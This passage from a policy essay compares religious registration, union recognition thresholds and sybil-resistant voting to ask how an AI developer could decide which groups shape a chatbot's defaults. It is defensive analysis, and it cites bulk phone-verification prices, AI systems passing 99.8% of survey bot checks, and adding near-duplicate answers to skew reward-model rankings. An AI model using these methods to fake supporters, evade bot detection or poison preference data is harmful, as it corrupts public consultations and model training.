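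The Constitutional Court overturned the refusal in December 2010, holding that the state may not force a religious group to unite with another against the group's own understanding of itself. The minister then registered the Vienna association, which made it an existing religion from which the federation had to differ. On the same day, the minister rejected the federation because its statutes were almost identical to the association's.

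The federation spent the next 11 years amending its statutes and changing its proposed name. It did not receive a full copy of its rival's statutes until January 2019, although the resemblance between the two was the reason for the refusals. That month it submitted a table of the differences, and the Vienna court took the new version as a sign that the federation was not committed to its doctrine. The court also found the federation's definition of a member too vague. It covered anyone in Austria who professed Alevism, including its rival's members. The ministry finally registered the federation in March 2022 as the Free-Alevi Denomination, after experts found its doctrine distinguishable.

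The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2024 that Austria had violated the federation's freedom of religion. It accepted that a state may ask a new group to distinguish itself from existing ones, so that the public does not confuse them. But it found the Vienna court's reasoning hard to follow, because that court had concluded both that the federation's doctrine was almost identical to its rival's and that nobody could establish what the doctrine was. The Vienna court had also refused to hear the federation's followers and then questioned whether they supported the changes. Lesseliers (2024), in *Föderation der Aleviten Gemeinden in Österreich v. Austria*, sees the judgment as a "silent expansion" of the protection of religious associations. One of the seven judges dissented.

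Austria now has three Alevi bodies. One is a recognised society, and the other two, the Old Alevis and Free Alevis, are listed as confessional communities in the education ministry's *Anhang B* (BMBWF, 2023). The same list includes a Shiite community separate from the recognised Islamic society. These splits are possible because a confessional community needs only 300 members. The higher membership threshold for recognised societies discourages splits. If a society with 20,000 members split in half, neither half could qualify as a new society. Joining together can help smaller groups gain recognition, and five smaller Christian groups share one place among the 16 recognised societies as the Free Churches.

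### Choosing which traditions an AI developer consults

The religious groups that a developer has chosen to invite to talks, as in Anthropic's dialogues, already form a top tier. If the developer later adopts a minimum membership, it will face Austria's problem, because some of these groups may be too small to qualify. Exempting them would favour whichever groups the company happened to meet first. It would do better to give notice and apply the same rule to old and new groups when each consultation ends. If the rule would exclude a small group whose advice has proved useful, the minimum is probably too high.

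Austria's 0.2% minimum would amount to 1.2 million people for a chatbot with 600 million users. That may be a reasonable condition for giving a group's preferences separate weight, but it is a poor test of whether the group can do useful work, such as reviewing draft answers about its faith, which requires a few knowledgeable people with time to spare. The developer can check for them by asking the group to review 50 answers as a trial.

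Long waits make even less sense for AI than for churches. Companies replace their models within months, so a group that had to wait five years would miss many model generations. A developer needs only enough time to check who the group is and whom it represents. For a large religion, published census figures may be enough evidence of size, in which case the developer can avoid collecting a list of believers.

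Whether a group is distinct matters little in deciding whether to hear it, but a great deal in deciding how much weight to give it. If every body has an equal say, a tradition that splits into three triples its influence. The developer can remove the incentive to split by weighting each body by its membership. Three branches with 300,000 users each would then together count for as much as one body with 900,000.

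The developer should not let a group it already consults decide whether another group is separate, just as the 2004 guidelines reject any veto by a registered religion over a new one. The developer could instead ask whether the two groups want different answers to the same question. The Vienna association and the federation might agree on most descriptions of Alevi worship, but they disagreed about whether Alevism is part of Islam. A chatbot whose developer had consulted only the first to register would have presented one side of that dispute as the Alevi view.

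## Support thresholds for recognising unions

A union needs an employer to negotiate with, whereas a registered religion can use its legal status without anyone's cooperation. Recognition obliges the employer to negotiate with the union over pay and other terms for a defined set of workers called the bargaining unit. Any agreement covers everyone in the unit, including people who voted against the union. The law therefore measures the union's support within that unit, not across the industry or the country.

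A duty to negotiate gives a union more than a hearing, because the talks recur and the union can respond to each offer, but it does not guarantee accommodation, since the employer may refuse every proposal. Unions can pressure an employer by striking, and the nearest equivalent for a chatbot's users is to switch to another product.

### The British procedure before and after April 2026

A British union normally asks the employer for recognition first. If the employer refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a public body that decides recognition disputes. According to the CAC's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1*, recognition covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and the employer must have at least 21 workers. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed two of the support tests from 6 April 2026.

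| Step | Before 6 April 2026 | Since 6 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Members make up at least 10% of the proposed unit, and a majority of its workers are likely to favour recognition | Members make up at least 10% of the proposed unit |
| Bargaining unit | The two sides agree on it, or the CAC decides | Same |
| Recognition without a ballot | Possible if most workers in the unit are members | Same |
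| Ballot | A majority of votes cast, and yes votes from at least 40% of the unit | A majority of votes cast |

At the application stage, unions often used petitions to show that a majority was likely to support them. The Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) says they no longer need to show this. The 10% test remains, and it counts union members. Members usually pay a subscription, so joining takes more commitment than signing a petition.

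One application under the old rules shows how an outside body can check support without identifying the supporters to the employer. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Application Progress*, a union said it had 42 members, about 70% of the proposed unit. It refused to give the employer their names, in case the employer victimised them, but offered the list to the CAC.

If most workers in the unit are union members, the CAC can recognise the union without a ballot. It may still order one, for example if many members say they do not want the union to bargain for them. In the year to March 2026, the CAC recognised unions without a ballot in 16 cases and held 11 ballots.

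The 2025 Act also lets ministers set the membership test between 2% and 10%, if both Houses of Parliament approve. In a unit of 1,000 workers, this could cut the number of members needed from 100 to 20. In a unit of 50, 2% is one person. But the Act allows different percentages for different cases, so ministers could keep a higher one for small units.

Ministers had not used this power by the end of October 2026. A government bulletin from that month still gives the figure as 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Great Britain’s New Union Access Rules Take Effect Oct. 30* (2026). In February, the minister Kate Dearden told Parliament that the government would consult later that year on changing it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026).

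### A vote of 390 to 100

Suppose a bargaining unit has 1,000 workers, of whom 390 vote for recognition and 100 vote against. The union wins under the new rule, with almost 80% of the votes cast. Under the old rule it would have failed, because it was ten votes short of the 400 needed to reach 40% of the unit.

The old requirement was an approval quorum. The union needed yes votes from at least 40% of those eligible to vote, as well as a majority of the votes cast. When turnout was below 80%, the share of votes cast that the union needed rose as turnout fell.

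| Turnout | Yes share needed before | Yes share needed now |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Impossible | Over 50% |
| 40% | 100% | Over 50% |
| 50% | 80% | Over 50% |
| 60% | 67% | Over 50% |
| 80% or more | Over 50% | Over 50% |

Supporters of the change argue that the old rule treated non-voters as opponents. In the example, the union lost because 510 workers did not vote, even though those who did backed it by almost four to one. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar* notes that turnout rules could defeat a union even when it had plenty of support. An employer could also avoid recognition by keeping interest in the ballot low.

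Employers now have to persuade workers to oppose recognition. The law firm briefing *Industrial relations reforms* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) points out that opponents must turn out and vote no. In the example, 290 of the 510 non-voters would have to do so to deny the union its majority.

The argument against the change is that a small minority can now bind everyone. In the same unit of 1,000 workers, a union could win recognition by 30 votes to 20, even if the other 95% did not vote. Removing the likely-majority test makes such a result more likely, because a union with 100 members can obtain a ballot without showing wider support. Workers who later regret the result can apply to end recognition, but rarely do. The CAC received one such application from workers in 2025/26, its first since 2018, and the applicants withdrew it.

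Unions still have a good reason not to apply too early, because a union that loses a ballot must wait three years before applying again for the same unit. Lower thresholds do not guarantee a win. In a May 2026 ballot at Apple Retail, 71 workers (81% of those who took part) voted against recognition, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026). The TUC, the federation of British unions, tells its representatives that turnout and organising still matter.

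On balance, the new rule suits a workplace, where an independent official runs the ballot, every eligible voter can be told about it directly, and the employer has the means and motive to campaign against recognition. Few of these conditions would hold in a vote among a chatbot's users, where nobody would have a strong reason to mobilise those who liked the existing default. That strengthens the case for requiring a minimum number of yes votes in a user vote.

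### Thirty per cent in the United States

American unions need more support to get a ballot. The National Labor Relations Board's guide *Conduct Elections* says a petition must show support from at least 30% of employees in the unit. Workers usually show their support on dated cards or signature sheets. The union then needs a majority of the votes cast, and an employer that refuses to bargain with a union that wins commits an unfair labour practice.

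The 30% figure is the board's reading of a law that refers to a "substantial number" of employees. Its purpose, according to an NLRB manual, is to avoid spending public money on needless elections, which does not require proof that the union will probably win. In a unit of 1,000, an American union needs 300 signatures and a British one needs 100 members, but signing a card is free, whereas union members usually pay dues.

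The Congressional Research Service notes that an employer can also recognise a union voluntarily, without an election, once a majority of workers have signed cards supporting it. Signing is quick but less private than a secret ballot, so colleagues or managers can pressure workers to sign or to refuse.

Railways and airlines have a separate system, whose history resembles the British change. The National Mediation Board, which runs their union elections, used to require support from a majority of all eligible workers. The board's *Representation Election Procedure* cites a 1947 opinion by the US attorney general that the board had the power to certify a union on a majority of votes cast. The board proposed this lower threshold in 2009 and adopted it in 2010. Two years later, opponents of the change obtained a law from Congress that raised the support needed to call an election to 50% of the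 workers concerned.

### How French unions share representation

Under British and American procedures, one union, or one joint group of unions, normally bargains for the unit. In France, several rival unions can represent the same workers. Until 2008, French law presumed that five national confederations were representative, much as Austria exempted its older churches from the membership test. Unions must now earn that status through workplace elections.

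To be recognised in a company, a union needs at least 10% of the votes cast in the first round of works council elections. It must also be independent, have transparent accounts and have existed for at least two years, among other conditions. The threshold is 8% for recognition across an industry or the whole country. Votes count towards these thresholds even when turnout is too low to fill the council's seats in that round.

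Unions that pass the test can negotiate, but an agreement normally needs the signatures of unions that together won more than half of the votes cast for representative unions. Suppose five unions stand in a company election:

| Union | Share of all votes | Share among representative unions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 47.7% |
| B | 28% | 31.8% |
| C | 18% | 20.5% |
| D | 7% | Excluded |
| E | 5% | Excluded |

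Union A is the largest, but its signature alone does not make an agreement valid. B and C can sign a valid agreement together because they have 52.3% between them. Since A has more than 30%, it can sign alone and then ask for a vote of all employees, where a majority of the votes cast would approve the agreement. In a US election with the same first-round result, A and B would go to a run-off, and the winner would represent everyone.

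The French system gives 88% of these voters a union in the negotiations, but the 12% who chose D or E have none. A union below the threshold can still appoint a workplace representative, who has most of a full delegate's rights but cannot negotiate agreements. The system also makes bargaining slower and lets an employer seek out whichever unions demand the least and together reach half. That risk is worth accepting when workers disagree about what they want, because a single union would have to settle those disagreements before negotiations began.

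### How the boundary of a unit decides the result

A union can win or lose the same workplace depending on which workers are in the bargaining unit. Suppose a company has 300 warehouse workers, 70% of whom want a union, and 700 office workers, 25% of whom do. If everyone votes, the union wins by 210 to 90 in a unit of warehouse workers but loses by 615 to 385 in a unit covering the whole company. The union will ask for the warehouse alone, and the employer will argue that the company has a single workforce.

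Neither the employer nor the union should have the final say on the bargaining unit. In Britain, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) decides if they cannot agree. By law it must consider above all whether the unit is compatible with effective management, but also the workers' characteristics and location and whether the unit avoids small, fragmented groupings. The CAC decided the unit in 13 cases in 2025/26 and accepted the union's proposal in nine.

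American officials ask whether the workers in a proposed bargaining unit share enough interests, such as similar duties, pay and supervisors. Under the statute, as published by OpenJurist, the extent to which employees have already organised "shall not be controlling". Without that limit, a union could propose a unit made up of its own supporters and then report overwhelming support.

Employers can also change a unit's size. If 110 of 1,000 workers are members, the union has 11% and can apply. If the employer then hires 150 people, none of whom becomes a member, the union's share falls to 9.6%. Under the 2025 Act, workers who join the unit after the CAC receives the application neither count towards the unit's size nor vote in the ballot, according to *Trade Union Recognition* by Thompsons, a law firm that acts for unions. In its annual report, the CAC expected this freeze to take effect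 later in 2026.

The freeze means new recruits will have to live with a result they could not influence. But a ballot soon after the application keeps their number small, and without the freeze one side could alter the electorate after seeing how much support the other has.

### Dissenters under exclusive representation

A certified American union is the exclusive representative of all workers in its bargaining unit. Workers who voted against it still depend on it, because they cannot choose another union to bargain for them and generally cannot negotiate separate terms that conflict with the collective agreement. Exclusivity gives the employer one agreement to follow and stops it from playing rival unions off against each other.

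*Emporium Capwell Co. v. Western Addition Community Organization* (1975) shows how far that dependence can go. Black employees at a San Francisco department store thought their union's grievance procedure was inadequate for addressing racial discrimination. They asked to deal directly with the company's president and picketed the store, and the company fired two of them. The US Supreme Court held that labour law did not protect their attempt to bargain separately, because only the union could bargain for the unit.

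American courts developed the duty of fair representation to limit a union's power as the exclusive representative of a group of workers. In *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad Co.* (1944), the exclusive union for railway firemen excluded Black workers from membership and negotiated an agreement that restricted their jobs. Bester Steele, a Black fireman, lost his post to white men with less seniority. The Supreme Court held that a union with exclusive power must represent everyone in the unit fairly and without hostile discrimination, whether or not they are members.

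Under *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967), a union breaches the duty only by acting arbitrarily, discriminatorily or in bad faith. A union can honestly decide to seek higher pay instead of longer parental leave, even if a minority of the unit strongly prefers the leave. The duty would have helped Steele, but it offers little to people whose representative treats them fairly and still disagrees with them. In disputes over values, these people are likely to far outnumber those in Steele's position.

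### The International Labour Organization's limits on minimums

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, distinguishes between the members a union needs to exist and the support it needs to bargain for everyone. Its Committee on Freedom of Association has criticised a requirement of 50 founding members as obviously too high, because workers in a small firm could never reach it, but has found that 20 does not seem excessive.

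The ILO's Committee of Experts accepts that a country may give exclusive bargaining rights to the union with the most support. It objects when a country requires a union to have the support of half the bargaining unit and lets no union bargain if none reaches that level. In that case, it says, all the unions in the unit should be able to bargain, at least for their own members.

This advice would have helped the union in the example of 390 votes to 100. Britain's old rule was milder than requiring half the unit, but it still left 390 workers with no right to a negotiator because ten more had not voted. The ILO's solution places very little burden on the other 610, as long as the employer can apply different terms to members and non-members. Bargaining only for members does not work where a single rule must apply to everyone, such as the time a shift starts.

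### Choosing the unit for an AI system

A developer measuring a group's support would first have to define the unit, and that choice could reverse the result. Suppose a chatbot has 600 million users, 100 million of them in one country. In that country, 60% of users want the default answer about grief to mention faith, compared with 30% elsewhere. The proposal has majority support in the country but only 35% support among all users.

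The best unit for measuring support is the set of people whose answers from the AI would change. If the developer can set defaults by country, the right unit for a change in a country with 100 million users is those users, because counting everyone else would let outsiders block it. If the product has one default worldwide, the unit has to be all users. A feature that only a church's members would switch on needs no support from anyone outside the church.

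The 40 million users in the country who do not want the change are better placed than a dissenting worker, because they can override a default in their own settings, while a worker can rarely opt out of a collective agreement. However, many people never open the settings, so the ability to opt out justifies lowering the threshold somewhat but not removing it.

Some model behaviours affect people who are not users. The studies of conversion advice found that models treat Jehovah's Witnesses unfavourably, and a Witness who has never used a chatbot still has an interest in what it tells her neighbours. Nearly all current Witnesses may want a warmer description, but if the unit also includes former members, many of them may want to keep the warnings about what people can lose by leaving. Neither boundary is neutral, so a developer that chose one after hearing both sides' demands would in effect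 be deciding between those demands.

Someone other than the developer and the applicant should therefore draw the boundary, using criteria published in advance. The developer should also fix the count of users on the day of the application. Otherwise, if the chatbot's user base doubled during a long campaign, a church's share of users would halve even if none of its members changed their minds.

### Who may speak for the group

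An organisation can meet a support threshold without speaking for the people it counts as supporters. The British government's guidance page *When the union applies for statutory recognition* says that only a certified independent union can apply, which excludes organisations the employer controls. It also says that an existing agreement with another union normally blocks an application. Employers could exploit this by signing an agreement with a compliant staff association. The 2025 Act now lets an independent union's application proceed, subject to a time limit, if the employer made such an agreement after receiving that union's request.

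An AI developer could similarly consult a friendly religious body and then tell critics that their faith already has a representative. To prevent this, an agreement with one organisation should never block a request from another. Groups should also disclose their funding, because a body that depends on money from the developer or a competitor may have reasons for its position that its members do not share.

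A body can be independent of the developer without being representative of its own members. A bishops' conference can explain Catholic doctrine with authority, but Catholics do not elect their bishops, and many disagree with them about contraception or divorce. If the conference asks a developer to state doctrine accurately, its expertise is what matters. If it asks for a chatbot to advise Catholic users in a particular way, the developer should ask a random sample of those users whether they want what the bishops propose.

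The French model is a better guide here than the American one. An employer has practical reasons to want one agreement with one union, but a developer can easily consult five organisations from the same tradition. When they disagree about a shared default, the developer could require support from organisations that together represent more than half of the members who have chosen a representative. Members would need a way to choose, such as a periodic vote or survey, because membership rolls alone would count people as represented by organisations they had never asked to speak for them.

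Any organisation that gains this role should have to report disagreement among its members, even when it opposes the dissenters. This requirement is stricter than the American duty of fair representation, under which a union can treat a minority honestly and still leave its preferences out of the negotiations. A developer needs to know about the disagreement to choose a default that respects both sides, such as asking the user which view she follows.

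## Fake and duplicate identities in online governance

Union support is easy to measure because an employer knows who its workers are. An AI developer's list of accounts is much less reliable. In computer science, a sybil is a false or duplicate identity that makes one person count as several. The sybil share is the fraction of all registered identities that are sybils.

Fake identities have already swamped at least one public consultation. In 2017, bots sent the US Federal Communications Commission nearly 18 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). The number of comments did not oblige the commission to act, but fake identities would do more harm under a rule that guaranteed a hearing to any group with 100,000 supporters.

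### Why sybils are hard to rule out

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studies networks in which computers get information about each other only through messages. A computer in such a network has three ways to check whether two others are distinct. It can consult a trusted authority, test them itself, or rely on computers it has already accepted.

A test for duplicate identities must demand something that one participant could not do twice at the same time. A system could send each newcomer a puzzle and reject late answers. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve 50 puzzles in time and pass as 50 participants. The puzzles must also go to everyone at once, because if newcomers can join one after another, the attacker can keep adding identities with the same machine indefinitely.

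Relying on existing members to vouch for newcomers is no safer. If each newcomer needs five vouchers, five colluding attackers can admit as many fake members as they like. Even a lone attacker can exploit honest members who test newcomers at different times. In a community of 1,000, the attacker can present a new identity to each separate set of five members and end up with 200 identities.

Douceur concludes that without a central authority, a large system cannot prevent sybils under realistic conditions. Many systems depend on such an authority without acknowledging it. A website that asks for a phone number, for instance, relies on phone companies to limit how many numbers one person can get.

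### When a threshold becomes a price

That limit is weak, because vendors sell access to phone numbers in bulk. Most platforms confirm a new account by texting a code to a phone, and *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) tracks what vendors charge to receive the code. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

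| Country of the phone number | Price per verification | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $8,000 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $10,000 |
| United States | $0.26 | $26,000 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $324,000 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $493,000 |

When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts with purchased phone numbers, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At the lower rate, a buyer who had to pay for the failures would spend about $1.24 per working account, still far less than the $10 a California campaign might pay for a genuine signature.

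Fake accounts are expensive to register with Japanese or Australian phone numbers because SIM cards cost more in those countries and buyers must show photo identification. These prices do little to protect a worldwide count of supporters, since an attacker can register accounts wherever numbers are cheapest. Requiring a minimum number of supporters in each of several countries, as European petitions do, makes fraud more expensive if the developer also requires local phone numbers.

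A threshold deters fraud only if faking enough supporters costs more than the standing is worth. Few people would pay $26,000 for a hearing, but a change to a chatbot's default behavior is worth much more. If a chatbot with 600 million users began recommending a particular counselling app to bereaved people, the app's owner might earn millions.

If standing is worth $1 million and a fake identity costs 26 cents, a developer would have to require about 3.8 million supporters to make fraud unprofitable. A church with 3 million members among the chatbot's users could not qualify honestly. If each identity cost $10 to fake, 100,000 supporters would be enough. Better verification therefore protects a valuable form of standing while burdening honest groups much less than a higher threshold does.

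### How large a majority protects a vote

No check removes every sybil, so Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, looked for a voting rule that tolerates some. They wanted a rule under which sybils could not impose a change without the support of most genuine voters, and genuine voters could still make a change that every sybil opposed.

Suppose 1,000 identities vote on a proposal, and 200 of them are sybils. If all the sybils and exactly half of the 800 genuine voters vote yes, the proposal gets 600 votes without majority support among real people. The developer should therefore require more than 600 yes votes, or more than 60%.

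The same reasoning applies to any sybil share s. The sybils contribute s of the votes, and half of the genuine voters contribute (1 − s)/2. Together they make up (1 + s)/2 of the votes, so a safe rule must require more than that share.

For the other guarantee, the worst case is that every sybil votes no. The yes side can then win at most 1 − s of the votes and needs more than (1 + s)/2, which is possible only if s is below one third.

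| Sybil share | Yes votes needed | Genuine support needed if all sybils vote no |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| 10% | Over 55% | Over 61% |
| 20% | Over 60% | Over 75% |
| 30% | Over 65% | Over 93% |
| 33.3% | Over 66.7% | Impossible |

The last column shows how much the rule favours the status quo. Sybils cannot impose a new default under this rule, but they can block a change that most genuine voters want. For example, if 20% of the 1,000 votes come from sybils and all of them oppose a change, it fails with 560 votes even though 70% of genuine voters support it.

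Shahaf and colleagues cite an earlier theorem about votes in which no option has a special status. In such votes, the only rules that give nobody a reason to create sybils adopt a unanimous choice if there is one and otherwise pick a winner at random. A bias toward the status quo avoids that lottery, which would be a much worse fallback when support is unclear.

*Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) adds that voters should always be able to choose the status quo. Otherwise, whoever writes the ballot can force a change by listing only new options. This rule guards against an organiser who wants change, but an AI developer may prefer the default it has already chosen. Raising the estimated sybil share from 10% to 30% raises the threshold for change from 55% to 65%. A developer that prefers its default would therefore benefit from an overestimate, so someone outside the company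 should make the estimate.

Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating the share of sybils (fake or duplicate accounts) by inspecting a random sample of voters and adding a safety margin. If inspectors find 60 fakes among 400 accounts, the estimate is 15%, and a reasonable margin for sampling error raises it to about 18%. A proposal then needs 59% of the vote to pass. But sampling does not correct for fakes that the inspectors fail to recognise. If they missed half the fakes in the sample, the true share would be 30%, and a proposal could reach 59% with the support of only 42% of genuine voters.

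### When most people do not vote

The 60% figure assumes that everyone votes, which almost never happens online. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. Let m be the fraction of the register who are genuine people but do not vote. In the worst case, all the sybils vote.

If nothing is known about the non-voters, a safe rule must allow for all of them opposing the change. Yes votes must then exceed (1 + s)/2 of the whole register, not of the votes cast. This is an approval quorum. With 20% sybils (s = 0.2), more than 60% of everyone registered must vote yes.

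Genuine voters can reach that quorum when sybils vote as a bloc only if 3s + 2m is less than 1, where s is the share of sybils and m is the abstention rate. With no sybils, abstention must stay below 50%, and with 10% sybils it must stay below 35%. Meir and colleagues prove that no voting rule can do better. They cite a participatory-budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. At that turnout, no rule could provide both guarantees even if every voter were real.

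The outlook improves if the people who vote are a random selection of genuine users. The original formula then applies to the votes cast, and sybils must make up less than a third of them. In the earlier example of a vote on grief, 65% of 2 million votes were yes, which would show majority support among genuine users as long as fewer than 600,000 of the votes were fake.

Six hundred thousand sybil accounts would cast 30% of the votes but make up only 0.1% of the chatbot's 600 million active users. A developer could therefore lose control of the vote even if 99.9% of its register were genuine, because all the sybils vote and very few genuine users do. The accounts would cost between $60,000 and $156,000 at British and American prices for phone verification.

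Abstention is rarely random, since people with strong views are more likely to vote. A developer can get closer to a random sample by choosing 2,000 accounts at random and working hard to get an answer from each. This also excludes most sybils (fake or duplicate accounts). If an attacker owned 600,000 of 600 million accounts, they could expect only about two invitations.

### Counting members

Membership thresholds must be raised to allow for sybils, which are fake or duplicate identities. If a group submits N registrations and a fraction s of them are sybils, it has N × (1 − s) genuine members. To be sure of T genuine members, the developer must require T/(1 − s) registrations. If 20% of registrations are sybils, a group needs 12,500 registrations to have 10,000 genuine members.

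The correction is fair only if s describes the group's own list. Under a general requirement of 12,500, an honest organisation with 10,000 real members and no fakes would fail, while a dishonest one with 5,000 real members could pass by buying 7,500 fake accounts, which would cost $1,950 at the American price. The developer should inspect a sample from each list and apply the sybil share it finds there. The honest group would then qualify with 10,000 registrations. The dishonest one, with a sybil share of 60%, would need 25,000, and each fake it added would raise the requirement further.

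Sybils can also distort a threshold set as a share of users, because they inflate the denominator. Three million church members are 0.5% of 600 million accounts. If 60 million of those accounts are duplicates and none belong to the church, its true share is nearly 0.56%. A developer that removes duplicates from the group's list but not from the total will understate the group's support.

### What each kind of check proves

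Any check on identity excludes some genuine people and requires others to reveal something about themselves.

| Check | What it proves | Whom it tends to exclude | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Someone could receive a code at that number | People who share a phone or have none | A number that may lead to a name |
| Government identity | A state has issued the person a document | People without papers, including many refugees | Usually a legal name and date of birth |
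| Biometric scan | The same body has not enrolled before | People far from a scanner or unwilling to use one | Images of the face or eyes, at least to the scanner |
| Vouching | Existing members accept the person | Newcomers and people who practise alone | Who knows whom |
| Personhood credential | An issuer has enrolled the person once | Anyone the issuer cannot enrol | Only that the holder has a valid credential |

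Government documents are much harder to obtain in bulk than phone numbers, but Adler and colleagues report that around 850 million people have no official identification. Members of a persecuted sect who do have identification may refuse to show it.

Of these checks, only vouching gives evidence that someone belongs to a particular group. The others can establish that 100,000 supporters are different people, but not that any of them are Buddhists. However, vouching is weak at preventing duplicates, for the reason Douceur gives, and it lets gatekeepers decide who counts. A developer could ask a group to vouch for its members and then use a separate check to ensure that none is counted twice.

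Biometric proof of personhood has one prominent commercial provider, World, formerly Worldcoin. Its scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's eyes and face, turns the images into an iris code and checks that the person has not enrolled before, according to the company's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. The scan gives the person a World ID to use with other services.

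World was expanding in 2026. In April it had about 17.9 million sign-ups by its own count, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). The dating app Tinder was extending a Japanese trial to the United States. In July the World Foundation raised $52 million to expand the use of World ID on Tinder, the video service Zoom and the signature service Docusign (Dina, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, 2026). World introduced tools for banks and AI agents in October (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026).

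In February, the trade publication Biometric Update reported that World's app had nearly 40 million users, of whom its scanner had verified just over 17 million. Even if every verified person used the same chatbot, they would make up only 3% of its 600 million users. A vote open only to verified people would overrepresent the places where World had put its scanners.

A developer that relied on World would also give one company power over who could vote. The conflict of interest would be greatest at OpenAI, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, is also behind World. He would have influence over both the chatbot's rules and the list of people entitled to challenge them.

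Personhood credentials are designed to reduce this dependence. Under the scheme that Adler and colleagues describe, many institutions could issue them, including governments, and an issuer would not have to scan anyone's body. It works as follows:

1. An issuer checks that someone is a real person, for instance from a passport or tax number, and gives them at most one credential.
2. The person stores the credential on their own device.
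3. When they register for a vote, the device proves cryptographically that it holds a valid credential not yet used there, without showing which one.
4. The voting service gives them a pseudonym that works only on that service, and refuses a second registration with the same credential.

Neither the issuer nor the service can use the credential to trace its holder from one site to another, even if they share their records. A developer could count a persecuted sect's supporters this way without learning their names. Adler and colleagues mention a Person Credential in British Columbia, Canada, as a similar existing system.

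Using several issuers protects privacy and limits each one's power, but it makes people harder to count because one person can get a credential from each issuer. If a vote accepted two issuers and only the supporters of a change used both, 400 supporters would beat 600 opponents by 800 votes to 600. The supermajority rule would block that result, because with a sybil share of about 29% the change would need 64% of the vote and would have only 57%. A safer design would let each voter choose among several issuers but accept only one issuer in each country.

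### Genuine people who lend their identities

None of these checks can stop a real person from passing a test and letting someone else use the result. Adler and colleagues warn that "authentication farms" could emerge, in which people verify accounts and hand them to bots. They note that bots already pay humans a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a related trade in AI accounts, in which an informal network resells American models in mainland China, where they are not officially available. The network includes farms that acquire accounts, and some participants may exploit people who provide biometric data. This network sells access to chatbots, but the same supply of verified accounts could also be used to cast votes about chatbots.

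Fortune (2023) reported that World gave a small amount of cryptocurrency to people who enrolled with an iris scan. This could attract people who need the money, and they may be more willing than most to lend their credential to someone else for a second payment, though the enrolment payment is not evidence that they do.

However sophisticated its scanner, an identity check can't make fraud cost more than renting credentials from real people. If enough people would lend theirs for $5 each, an attacker could rent 100,000 for $500,000. That cost would protect a hearing very well, but not a default worth $1 million to a sponsor.

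A developer can make lending credentials less useful by requiring a new identity check at the time of the vote, so that a credential sold months earlier no longer works. A secret ballot also helps if lenders cast their own votes, because the buyer cannot confirm that they voted as promised. Secrecy doesn't help if the lender hands over an unlocked phone. For a valuable default, staff should also question a random sample of supporters, as they would for a petition.

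Someone may ask an AI agent to read a long proposal and vote on their behalf, and there is no obvious reason to reject that vote. A credential could tie each agent to a person, so that someone with 20 agents still has only one vote.

### AI-generated survey respondents

Surveys avoid some of the problems of petitions because the developer decides whom to ask. But many online surveys draw on panels that anyone can join, and AI systems can now answer them. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported in 2025 that an AI system passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless respondents, in 6,000 trials.

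Westwood also calculated that in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election, between 10 and 52 false answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. Each false answer would have cost about five cents.

The polls were vulnerable mainly because the race was close. If 70% of respondents in a survey of 1,000 users favoured a change, there would still be a majority after removing 52 fake answers. Small groups are much easier to misrepresent. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten genuine members of a religion with 1% of the population, so ten fake respondents claiming to belong to it could supply half of its apparent opinions.

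The risk of fake respondents also depends on how a survey recruits people. If researchers pick addresses at random and write to the residents, an outsider cannot sign up a thousand invented people. Random selection does not guarantee sincere answers, however, because someone who receives a genuine invitation can still let a chatbot write the answers. A developer that consults the public should therefore publish how it recruited participants as well as how many there were.

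### Near-identical answers in training data

Duplicate answers can distort what a model learns even if every rater is a real person. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) studied "approximate clones" in the comparisons that train a reward model, the network that scores a chatbot's answers. Approximate clones are near-identical answers, such as two replies that differ by one adjective.

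The standard training method ranks answers by how often they win against all the other answers in the data, much as the Borda count does. In the earlier example with 23 voters, the Borda count elected C ("leave it out") with 25 points, ahead of B ("ask first") with 24. If someone adds a reworded copy of C that people like just as much, B beats the copy in 13 of the 23 rankings and rises to 37 points. C gains only 11.5, because people split evenly between it and its copy, and finishes with 36.5. B now wins, although no voter has changed how they rank the original answers.

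Someone who supplies answers for comparison could improve their favourite's ranking by adding many versions of an answer it usually beats. The same distortion can also happen by accident, because language models generate most of the answers raters see and often produce near-duplicates.

Procaccia and colleagues solve the problem by giving less weight to answers that resemble others. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the fraction of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer. In their illustration, three answers are at corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside it raises the combined weight of the two only slightly, to 0.42. Under the standard method, their combined share would rise from the single answer's third to a half.

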